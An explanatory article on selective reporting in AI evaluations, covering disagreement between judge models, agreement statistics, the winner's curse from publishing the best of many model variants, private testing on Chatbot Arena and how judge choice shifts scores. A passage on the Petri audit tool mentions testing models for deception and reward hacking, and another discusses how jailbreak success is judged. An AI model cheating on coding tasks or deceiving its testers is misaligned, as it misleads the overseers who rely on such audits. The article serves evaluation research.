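# Selective reporting in AI evaluations that use several models, and procedures for handling disagreement between models

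## How several models come to disagree in one evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it behaves. Companies run evaluations before they release a model, governments to check for dangerous abilities, and researchers to compare systems. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which produce long free-form text and, increasingly, long strings of actions on a computer. Evaluators cannot grade this output with a simple answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive, so other models do much of the grading and checking.

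Models in the same evaluation often disagree about an item, and how the evaluator handles each disagreement can change the published number. Selective reporting means publishing some of the results obtained and leaving out others because of what they show. It usually results from cherry-picking, which means looking at the outcomes and then choosing the model, run, judge or example that favours a conclusion. This is easy to do with several models, since the evaluator can run three and write about only one.

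### System, judge, reviewer

A model can serve in an evaluation as the system under test, as a judge that grades or compares other models' outputs, or as a reviewer that looks for faults in an output or in the test itself. What counts as a disagreement depends on the role.

Two systems under test disagree when they respond differently to the same input. Finding such differences is often the reason for running the test. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) gave three models matched clinical cases with incomplete evidence and compared whether each one decided, asked for more or deferred. The Gemini and GPT models chose differently in 33.5% of cases, and the Qwen and GPT models in 61.5%. These figures don't show which model chose well, or whether two different choices might both have been acceptable. *Doc2CI* (2026), a study of models that write configuration files for automatic software testing,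 examined why models differed on 852 descriptions where the best model scored well and the worst scored badly. Such a gap can occur because some models lack the ability, because the description allows several correct answers, or because the scoring is at fault. Most of the gaps did not come from a lack of ability. In one case, two models turned "Use Ubuntu 22.04" into different settings, both of which were correct.

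Judges disagree when they grade the same output differently. Several judges that grade the same items form a panel. Petri, an open-source testing tool from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because it separates the models' roles. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes how an auditor model invents a scenario and simulates the user and the surrounding software, a target model acts within the scenario, and a judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each target on 181 scenarios with each of two auditors, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per target. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro served as both targets and judges. Anthropic has made Petri part of its alignment assessment, which checks for tendencies such as deception, for every Claude model since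 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The auditor in Petri affects the scores even though it doesn't assign them. When Slater's team changed only the background material that the auditor could read, one pairing of auditor and target had its average score for reward hacking (here, cheating on impossible coding tasks) rise from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale.

Judges sometimes disagree because they are measuring different things. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) traces how the definition of a successful one has changed. Early studies counted any reply that did not open with a stock refusal phrase, while later ones give a judge a structured rubric. A rambling, useless answer to a request for a poison recipe would count as a success under the early definition but might well not under a rubric. In other cases one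 judge is wrong, and the disagreement does not show which. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two judges on 874 answers about Indian financial regulation and found that they agreed on 79.9%. Either judge could have been wrong on the rest, so the study used human adjudication.

When a reviewer looks for faults, disagreement arises if someone rejects a fault it proposes. *From Small to Large* (2026) used a model to check the official answers to 612 medical questions, and the model flagged 136 of them. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, examined every flag, after which 125 remained. Removing those questions raised every tested model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

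Reviewers can also differ when one reports a fault and another, reading the same material, does not mention it. This is harder to interpret, because the second reviewer may have rejected the fault or missed it. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its design. Models search benchmarks for defects, and a judge then decides whether each finding matches a defect that experts already know, but not whether an unmatched finding is real.

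All the roles appear in a study of AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes from a consultation. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three scribes on 142 consultations. In twelve passes, a reviewing model proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 cleared its own filter for importance. Two models from different families then tried to refute each one, and a third model decided the cases where they disagreed. That left 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one. When the team repeated part of the work with a more lenient instruction but the same model, evidence and settings, the share of candidate errors that survived rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A "judge" therefore has to mean the model together with its instructions, settings and software, because changing any of these can produce a different judge under the same name.

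### One hundred transcripts

In an invented example, a team tries to provoke a chatbot into harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and collects 100 transcripts. Three judges, A, B and C, mark each transcript as harmful or not harmful.

| Judges that flag the transcript as harmful | Number of transcripts |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 6 |
| A and B only | 2 |
| A and C only | 1 |
| B and C only | 8 |
| A only | 3 |
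| B only | 4 |
| C only | 16 |
| None | 60 |

An attack success rate is the share of adversarial attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden behaviour. Of 100 transcripts from one chatbot, judge A flags 12, B flags 20 and C flags 31, which gives three different rates. Combining the verdicts gives a rate of 17% if a majority of judges must flag a transcript, 6% if all three must, and 40% if one is enough.

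Each of these choices is defensible. The team might prefer A because it raises few alarms, or C because it catches cases that the others miss. A majority vote reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks. Requiring unanimity makes sense when a false accusation does serious harm, while counting any single flag is better for a first screening, where a miss is worse. A developer who publishes 12% and a critic who publishes 31% are both reporting real measurements of the same transcripts.

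When three judge models checked the same assertions for the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), Claude passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 passed 41.7%. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found that the choice of judge model mattered more than the prompt or the rating scale.

The team might want to reassure readers by reporting how well its judges agree. Judges A and B give the same verdict on 84 of the 100 transcripts, which sounds high. But most transcripts are harmless in the eyes of both, and two judges that flagged 12% and 20% at random would still agree about 73% of the time. Kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

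κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, describe kappa as the proportion of agreement that remains after chance agreement is removed. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For A and B, kappa is (0.84 − 0.728) / (1 − 0.728), or about 0.41. For B and C it is 0.40, and for A and C only 0.18. Joseph Fleiss's extension to more than two raters gives 0.32 for the whole panel, compared with an average raw agreement of 77%. A report could therefore choose which agreement figure to give, such as "84% agreement" for A and B or "a kappa of 0.18" for A and C.

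The same gap appears with real judges. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a standard set of paired chatbot answers. Raw agreement of 85% there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper also measured test–retest disagreement, the share of a judge's verdicts that change when it rules again on the same items under the same setup. A low share is only limited evidence that a judge is sound, since a judge that always preferred the first of two answers would never change its verdict.

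### What becomes of a split verdict

In the example, the judges disagree on 34 transcripts. Each of these needs a disposition, which is a recorded decision on how to handle the disagreement, with a reason. The evaluator can uphold the flag, reject it, leave it unresolved, exclude the transcript or escalate it to an adjudicator, a person or model that decides the items on which the first judges split. Excluding all 34 leaves 6 harmful transcripts out of 66, or 9%, which none of the counts above produced. Escalating all 34 could produce anything from 6% to 40%, depending on the adjudicator's decisions.

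The record should include the reason for each rejection, because "rejected" can cover quite different judgements. A physician on Fox's team reviewed nine candidate errors that the panel had rated important but still rejected, on grounds such as documentation convention and immateriality. The physician judged all nine to be real failures. A reader who saw only "rejected" would probably conclude that the notes were fine.

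A disposition protocol is a set of rules, ideally fixed before anyone sees the results, for handling every disagreement between models. The term does not name an established standard, and the practice is mostly called adjudication, arbitration or tie-breaking. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, three judges assess each case independently, and if they differ on any label, the case goes to a fourth model called the adjudicator.

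### Selection without intent

Researchers can report results selectively without intending to. Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in a study that can be made after seeing how they affect the result, such as which data to exclude, which measure to use and when to stop. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that this flexibility raises the rate of false positives in psychology far above the field's nominal limit of 5%. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists the equivalent choices in AI experiments, including the model family and version, the wording of the prompt, the rule for retrying failed responses and the treatment of refusals. Vaccaro writes that researchers can work through these options "intentionally or inadvertently" until the desired result appears.

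Researchers can report results selectively without meaning to. The usual explanation comes from *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013). Fishing means running many tests and reporting the best one. Gelman and Loken think it is more common for a researcher to run a single reasonable test, but one that they would have replaced with a different, equally reasonable test if the data had come out differently. Each step seems to follow from the data, so the researcher doesn't feel that they are making a choice. The reported significance is still too strong, because it doesn't account for the tests that other data would have prompted.

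Their argument concerns significance tests, but it also applies to the 100 transcripts. Suppose the evaluator reads the 16 transcripts that only C flagged, decides that C flags too much, drops it and reports B's 20%. If those 16 had looked alarming, the evaluator would have kept C. The evaluator computed only one figure and hid nothing on purpose, but the figure still depends on a choice made in response to the verdicts.

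Honest studies often make such choices. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which examines how models handle conflicting instructions, compared five judges on the same 120 responses and chose DeepSeek-v3.2 as its main judge because that model agreed with the majority of the others on 84% of items. The choice came after the verdicts, but it was based on agreement between judges rather than on the study's conclusion, and the paper gives the reason and a second scoring by another model. Slater and colleagues started with Claude Sonnet 5 as their only judge but switched to a panel of three open models after a high rate of refusals. That change seems sensible, and readers can assess it because the paper reports it.

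If a paper doesn't report disagreement between models, readers usually have nothing to assess. Vaccaro notes that a paper can present results from GPT-4 without mentioning tests of Claude and Gemini. Extra runs take seconds and cost pennies, so the temptation to report selectively is constant. Vaccaro tested whether an initial number pulls a model's later estimates towards it, using 2,430 defensible configurations of one experiment. Depending on the configuration, the effect was reversed, absent or stronger than is typical in people.

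Psychology and medicine adopted preregistration as a remedy. A preregistration is a dated, unalterable record of a study's plan, made before anyone collects the data. If the red-teaming team had registered "majority of A, B and C" before the run, its headline figure would be 17%, and anyone who checked could see a later switch to A's 12%. Registration would show only that the team did not choose the rule because of the number it produced, and the majority could still be wrong about the chatbot.

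## Reporting the best of several model variants

A company that trains a model usually ends up with several variants, which differ in training data, settings or random seed. It can test them all and publish only the best score. That score is a real measurement, and the company may be right to release that variant, but the score will on average overstate the variant's ability. A high score reflects both ability and luck, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

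### The size of the overstatement

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and a model would, in the long run, answer half of all such questions correctly. Its score on these particular 500 depends partly on which questions happen to be on the test. The standard error, which is the typical size of this variation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2 percentage points.

A single variant is as likely to score too low as too high. Suppose the company has 27 equally good variants whose sampling errors are independent. The highest of 27 normally distributed scores is on average about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will score about 54.5% on average, although its true accuracy is 50%.

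In practice, variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so their luck is not independent. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, which gives the company nothing to choose between. Only the luck that is specific to each variant inflates the maximum. If the scores of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess is

excess = (expected maximum of k standard normal draws) × (standard error) × √(1 − ρ)

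With a correlation of 0.56, the 4.5 points shrink to about 3.

| Variants tested | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Excess if independent (points) | Excess at a correlation of 0.56 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 3.7 |

Four variants already produce half the excess that 27 do, so a cap on the number of variants has to be strict to make much difference. Lengthening the test from 500 to 2,000 questions also helps, because it halves every excess in the table.

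The variants will usually differ in ability too, so the winner's lead is partly luck and partly real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the split. The fraction of the lead that is real equals the fraction of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. If the 27 variants differ in true ability as much as they differ by luck, the best one will lead the average by about 6.3 points, and half of that lead will be real. The company will have found a model about 3.2 points better than its average variant and overstated that model's score by about the same amount.

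Hu and Tang also measured the effect in systems that improve themselves. In each round, a Qwen model (one of Alibaba's open models) wrote four new versions of its own instructions and kept the best if it beat the current version on a small set of test questions, which stayed the same in every round. In a preregistered study, the final score on these questions exceeded the accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. In earlier runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first round were real improvements. Much of the steady progress recorded in such a system's log can therefore be luck.

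The simplest remedy is to choose the variant using one set of questions and report its score on another. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions were enough to remove the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. A more precise estimate requires more fresh questions.

The winner's curse also affects public rankings where no results are hidden. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks with 173 entries. They repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries again on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They rescaled this difference to estimate how much of the published winner's score was due to luck. For the two entries tied for first on SWE-bench Verified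 at 79.2%, the estimate was 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that.

The overstatement of 0.9 points is much smaller than 4.5, even though 173 entries competed, because most of them were too weak to win by luck and the standard error is smaller at 79% accuracy than at 50%. To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked each benchmark's winner on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. Averaged over the benchmarks, the gap between the two scores was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 after it. But the method needs the results of every entry, so it can't correct for variants that a company tested and never published.

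### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of unpublished variants comes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, then Arena), a website where people type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the difference between two AI models' scores to predict how often one beats the other. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

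*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public data left out private tests, so the team collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company when its answers consistently named that company. They found 10 private variants from Google, none from academic labs, and 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found another 16 Meta variants on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

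These counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about its maker. The team never saw the private scores, so it could count Meta's 27 variants but not measure how much Meta gained by choosing among them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. The paper discloses this and says the study began when the company noticed that Arena was showing Cohere's model to users less often than rival models.

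To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a provider that tests many variants and publishes the best. The paper reports the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In a small experiment on the site, the team also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

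The experiment with identical copies is weaker evidence than it looks. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is the usual 95% interval, the scores of two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A provider that always published the better of two such scores would gain about 6 points on average.

The operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about the spread of the variants' scores. Their own simulation, based on real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points for the best of 50 identical variants after 3,000 votes each. They added that this gain fades once the released model collects new votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the paper fails to separate variants that score higher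 by luck from those that users prefer. They saw no problem with a provider finding the variant that users prefer, since a benchmark is meant to help people find the best model.

The operators are probably right about the effect of luck. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena score is roughly 6 points, and the best of 50 equally good variants should score about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. That is close to the operators' figure of 11 and far from 100. Fresh votes reduce the excess, but only gradually if the old votes still count. An 11-point excess from 3,000 votes would fall to about 7 points after 2,000 fresh votes, and to below 3 after 9,000.

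Their answer on real differences is less convincing. A variant can be better at winning Arena votes without being better at much else. Singh and colleagues found some support for this when they trained models on data from the site. As the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with answers graded by a model, so the result may not carry over to human votes. Even if it doesn't, a provider with 27 attempts can find the variant that best suits Arena's users, which a competitor with one attempt can't do, so the ranking partly measures how many variants each company tried.

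Another, simpler problem with Llama 4 was that Arena ranked a different model from the one Meta released. Arena wrote in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is worse than picking one lucky variant, because the published table combines the best variant's score on each benchmark and no single model achieved all of them.

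The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was an "unstated policy". LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which the operators date to March 2024, already let providers test unreleased models anonymously. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future version would "explicitly state" that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing policy did not make this clear.

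Arena has since changed its policy, though not in the way Singh and colleagues most wanted. They had asked Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit the number of variants, for example to three at a time per provider. By September 2025, LMArena's (2025) policy explicitly allowed multiple private variants. It also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until the released model had collected enough fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) added a requirement for models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The provider must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The next version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

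These changes address luck and swapped models, but readers still can't tell how many variants a provider tried. Arena still shares the results of private tests only with the provider, who can also withdraw a variant before testing ends. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

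Arena can collect new votes, but most benchmarks have a fixed set of questions, and outsiders see only the final score. They can't correct it with the formula above, because they know neither the number of hidden variants nor the correlation between them. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants there could have been before a published lead stopped being convincing. This resembles Robert Rosenthal's 1979 "file drawer" calculation of how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

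Their method compares a provider's published model with one fixed competitor. The provider has privately scored k variants and published the best, so the visible lead is

M = (highest of the k variants' scores) − (competitor's score).

Yang and Chen assume that scores are normally distributed and measure them in units of the standard error. They treat each variant's score as the sum of its true ability and three kinds of luck. The first comes from the difficulty of the questions and affects every model on the leaderboard, the second affects all variants in the family, and the third affects a single variant. Two correlations describe how large these parts are: ρ_w between two variants of the same family, and ρ_b between a variant and the competitor. Luck that affects every model cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's.

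The null hypothesis is that none of the k variants is truly better than the competitor. To reject it safely, one has to consider the case in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead. That is the case in which all k variants are exactly as good as the competitor, since a weaker variant would have less chance of coming out on top. The probability of a lead larger than m is then

Pr(M > m) = E[ 1 − Φ( (m − G) / √(1 − ρ_w) )^k ]

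Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and G is the luck that all k leads share, including the competitor's luck. G has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 + ρ_w − 2ρ_b. For a given G, the variants' remaining luck is independent, so Φ(…) is the probability that one variant's lead stays below m, and its kth power is the probability that all k leads do. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that at least one lead exceeds m, and E averages the result over G.

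Dividing the lead by its standard deviation, √(2(1 − ρ_b)), gives a z-score. To be significant in an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level, a lead needs a z-score above 1.645. Hidden variants raise that threshold. The table shows Yang and Chen's thresholds for 27 variants when ρ_b is 0.5.

| Correlation between variants (ρ_w) | z-score needed with 27 variants | Equivalent number of independent variants |
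|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 |

A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tries and makes no assumption about correlation, requires 2.90.

The calculation can also start from a published lead. At each value of ρ_w, Yang and Chen find the largest k for which the probability of such a lead under the null hypothesis is at most 5%. Plotting k against ρ_w gives a curve for that lead. If the curve passes through 17 at a correlation of 0.56, the lead is convincing as long as the provider tried no more than 17 variants and every pair of them had a correlation of at least 0.56. An average correlation of 0.56 isn't enough, because one unusual member in a family of near-copies can leave the average high while giving the provider another real chance at a lucky score.

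The result depends heavily on ρ_w, which is easy to measure wrongly. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. When they pooled all the questions, the correlation between the variants' right and wrong answers was 0.90. But leaderboards of this kind rank models by the plain average of their benchmark scores, and the correlation between those averages was 0.46.

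The results differ because the two calculations weight the benchmarks differently. MMLU supplies more than nine tenths of the questions, so it dominates the pooled figure. The average score counts the two benchmarks equally, and the GSM8K result is much noisier because it rests on far fewer questions. GSM8K therefore accounts for 91% of the luck in the average, and the variants had a correlation of only 0.40 on it, compared with 0.94 on MMLU. In the earlier example with 500 questions and 27 variants, a correlation of 0.90 would imply an excess of 1.4 points, while 0.46 would imply 3.3, so an auditor who used the pooled figure would miss more than half of the excess.

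The correlation of 0.46 comes from treating the individual questions as a random sample while keeping MMLU's 57 subjects fixed. When Yang and Chen treated the subjects as the random sample instead, the correlation of the average score rose to 0.92. A different mix of subjects would raise or lower all five variants' scores together, and this shared effect now accounts for most of the variation in their scores. The right figure is 0.46 if the score is meant to describe ability in these 57 subjects, and 0.92 if it is meant to describe general knowledge more broadly.

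Yang and Chen then audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. They examined 394 claims that one model was better than the model from another provider just below it. Of these, 391 failed the ordinary test, even before any correction for hidden variants. The median z-score was 0.17, about a tenth of what the test requires. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores, so the leaderboard may still separate strong models from weak ones, but it almost never supported a claim to be one place ahead of a rival. Xu and colleagues similarly found that their method could not separate the top 13 entries on SWE-bench Verified. Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position.

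Hidden variants matter for the few leads that pass the ordinary test. The top model's lead on the first version of the leaderboard had a z-score of 2.61. After allowing for uncertainty in their other estimates, Yang and Chen found that this lead could remain significant with 8 hidden variants if the correlation was at least 0.56, with 27 if it was at least 0.849, and with 30 if it was at least 0.86. On the second version, the lead of a model in fourth place had a z-score of 3.01 and remained significant after every correction they applied for 27 variants at a correlation of 0.56.

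None of this shows that any provider on the leaderboard tested variants in secret. The number 27 comes from Meta's tests on Arena, a different platform, and is only a reference point. Public records show that repeated submission was normal. Organisations on the Open LLM Leaderboard submitted six models each on average, and 3.2% submitted at least 27, but these may have been different models rather than variants of one.

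A more serious limit is that the method assumes the provider fixed its set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. Developers often test a model, look at the score, adjust the model and test again, as Hu and Tang's systems did. The curve doesn't cover this practice or models that have seen the test questions in training. Rejecting the null hypothesis also shows only that at least one of the provider's variants beats the competitor, and that variant may not be the published one. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask providers for the number of variants they tested and a record showing that they fixed the set in advance, which is a form of preregistration.

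### Weak baselines and chosen benchmarks

Publishing the best variant is one of many questionable research practices, a term from psychology for ways of improving a result that fall short of fraud. In machine learning, most of them involve contamination, misreporting or cherry-picking. Contamination means that information from the test has influenced the model, for instance because the questions were in its training data. Misreporting means describing a model or its results misleadingly, such as by leaving out failed experiments or giving a single score without a margin of error. Cherry-picking includes choosing the variant, random seed, prompt, testing software, benchmark or competitor that makes a model look best.

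Comparing a new method with a weak baseline is a common form of cherry-picking. A paper that introduces a new method usually compares it with existing ones, called baselines, and the researchers run both themselves. They can pick a weak baseline, or they can spend weeks tuning their own method and run the baseline once with its default settings. The second case is another example of the best-of-k problem. If two methods are equally good and the researchers report the best of 27 configurations of their own against a single run of the other, their method has an expected lead of 3 to 4.5 points in the 500-question example. Researchers tend to keep adjusting their own method when its results are disappointing, and have less reason to do the same for a competitor's.

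Choosing benchmarks after seeing the results works in much the same way. Suppose two equally good models take ten different benchmarks of 500 questions each, both score near 50%, and the chance variation in their scores is independent. The difference between the two scores on any one benchmark has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Each model will probably lead on about half of the benchmarks, and on its best one it will lead by about 5 points on average. Each developer can then claim a clear win by publishing only the benchmarks that favour its model. A developer can also be selective within a single benchmark by choosing a subset of the questions or, if the answers need a judge, by choosing the judge.

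## Choosing which model does the measuring

An evaluator who dislikes a result can send the same answers to a different judge model. Several studies have measured how much results change when only the measuring model changes. The problem also affects social scientists, who use models to label speeches, essays and news reports before analysing them statistically.

### Verdicts that change while the score stays put

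Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts. For each prompt, a judge compares a candidate model's answer with a baseline model's. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) used GPT-4.1 mini as the candidate and o3-mini as the baseline, kept both sets of answers fixed, and varied only the judge.

The main judge, GPT-4.1, compared each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and each time gave one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. Yorke coded the verdicts from −2 to 2 and averaged the two results. A positive average counted as a win for the candidate, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The overall score runs from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are level.

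Yorke varied the judge's instructions in three ways, which gave eight setups. The judge used either Arena-Hard's own criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or returned only a label, and it either was or was not told that the task was coding assistance. Yorke ran every setup twice and the default setup a third time, for a total of 17 runs. All the runs took place on one day and used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 with the temperature at zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output.

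The three default runs gave similar scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but pairs of runs with this same setup disagreed on average about the outcome of 21.2% of the prompts. Of the 496 prompts with complete results, only 131 had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

These changes barely affect the score because they mostly cancel. Between the first two default runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in the candidate's favour and 49 in the baseline's, leaving a surplus of seven. If a tie counts as half a win and each change is worth half a win, that surplus moves the candidate's win rate by only 0.7 points. When n changes are equally likely to go either way, the surplus is typically around √n, so 100 changes leave a surplus of about ten.

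The changes reliably cancel out only when they don't tend in one direction. A new judge or instruction can push most of them the same way.

| Change to the judge | Size of the change in score (points) | Prompts with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (default setup run again) | about 1 | 21.2% |
| Coding-assistance statement added | 0.47 | 23.3% |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 0.49 | 26.9% |
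| Label without reasoning | 4.09 | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4.1 | 0.18 | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of GPT-4.1 | 3.97 | 35.0% |

The last two rows come from separate, less controlled runs in May 2026. Yorke ran Gemini and Claude once each, and the software and settings differed along with the model. Gemini changed more outcomes than Claude but hardly moved the score, while Claude's changes mostly went against the candidate and lowered its score by about four points.

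Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini as the judge would give nearly the same overall result for these two models, but a substantially different list of individual answers to pick out for a safety review. Changing the judge's instructions can alter the overall result. Asking GPT-4.1 for a label without reasoning lowered the candidate's score from 53.5, a narrow lead, to 49.4, just behind the baseline. Most of that drop came from an increase in ties, from 18.5% to 43.5% of prompts.

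### Test–retest disagreement as the baseline

It would be misleading to say that choosing Gemini changed 38.3% of the outcomes. Some of them would have changed if GPT-4.1 had simply judged the same answers again. To isolate the effect of a new setup, Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' test–retest disagreement from the disagreement between them:

excess = D(A, B) − ½ [D(A, A) + D(B, B)]

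D(A, B) is the share of prompts on which a run of setup A and a run of setup B give different outcomes, and D(A, A) is the share on which two runs of A differ.

The reason for this particular subtraction is clear from a single prompt. Suppose that setup A gives outcome i (win, tie or loss) with probability pᵢ, that setup B gives it with probability qᵢ, and that runs are independent. Two runs of A differ with probability 1 − Σpᵢ², and a run of A differs from a run of B with probability 1 − Σpᵢqᵢ. Putting these into the formula gives

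excess = ½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

The excess disagreement is zero if the two setups have the same probabilities and positive if they don't. For example, suppose A calls a win 80% of the time and a tie 20% of the time, while B always calls a win. A and B disagree in 20% of comparisons. Two runs of A disagree in 32%, and two runs of B never disagree, so the average disagreement within a setup is 16%. The excess is 20 − 16 = 4 points.

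By this measure, the coding-assistance statement had an excess of 3.8 points and the accuracy-first criteria had 6.7, so most of the disagreement under these instructions was ordinary rerun noise. The label-only setup had an excess of 28.2 points and was far more repeatable than the default, with test–retest disagreement of only 5.6%. An evaluator who chose a judge for its consistency would therefore pick this setup, although the data contain no evidence that its verdicts are more accurate. Yorke could check verdicts against correct answers for only four prompts.

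For the swap to Gemini, Yorke could subtract only GPT-4.1's own disagreement between May and August, which leaves 19.0 points. A rerun would therefore have produced roughly half of the 38.3% anyway. The estimate is rough because Gemini's own repeatability is unknown and the model behind the name "GPT-4.1" may have changed between the two dates. Agreement figures should likewise be compared with a model's agreement with itself rather than with a perfect score. GPT-4.1 and Gemini had a kappa of 0.435, while GPT-4.1 had a kappa of only 0.763 with itself.

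The 21.2% is probably high for judges in general. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Ayyagari suspects the cause is cloud servers, where different users' requests share hardware and small rounding differences can change a close decision, but did not test this. Yorke deliberately chose two models that score close to 50% against each other, which produces many close decisions. When the default setup had produced a tie, 43.4% of outcomes changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had produced a strong preference.

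### Equal accuracy, different leniency

Arena-Hard has no answer key, so a change of verdict there can't be called an error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used a task in which judges can be wrong. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Ten models, given the official answers, then judged whether each response was correct. Varying the prompt length and the amount of reasoning gave 60 judge designs.

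The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and even the worst design reached 92.7%, but they differed in the kind of mistake they made. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer as correct. Switching the model changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points. A long, detailed prompt lowered average leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%.

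Leniency matters because it determines the direction in which errors push the score. If a judge has an error rate of e and a leniency of λ, it wrongly accepts a share eλ of the answers and wrongly rejects a share e(1 − λ). The tested model's score is then off by

eλ − e(1 − λ) = e(2λ − 1)

A judge with a 3.5% error rate raises the score by 3.5 points if all its errors are false positives and lowers it by 3.5 points if they are all false negatives. Two judges with this error rate and a leniency gap of 56.1 points would produce scores 3.9 points apart. This difference is small for most purposes, but it exceeds many of the leads that developers advertise. It grows with the error rate, so it would be larger on tasks that are harder to judge.

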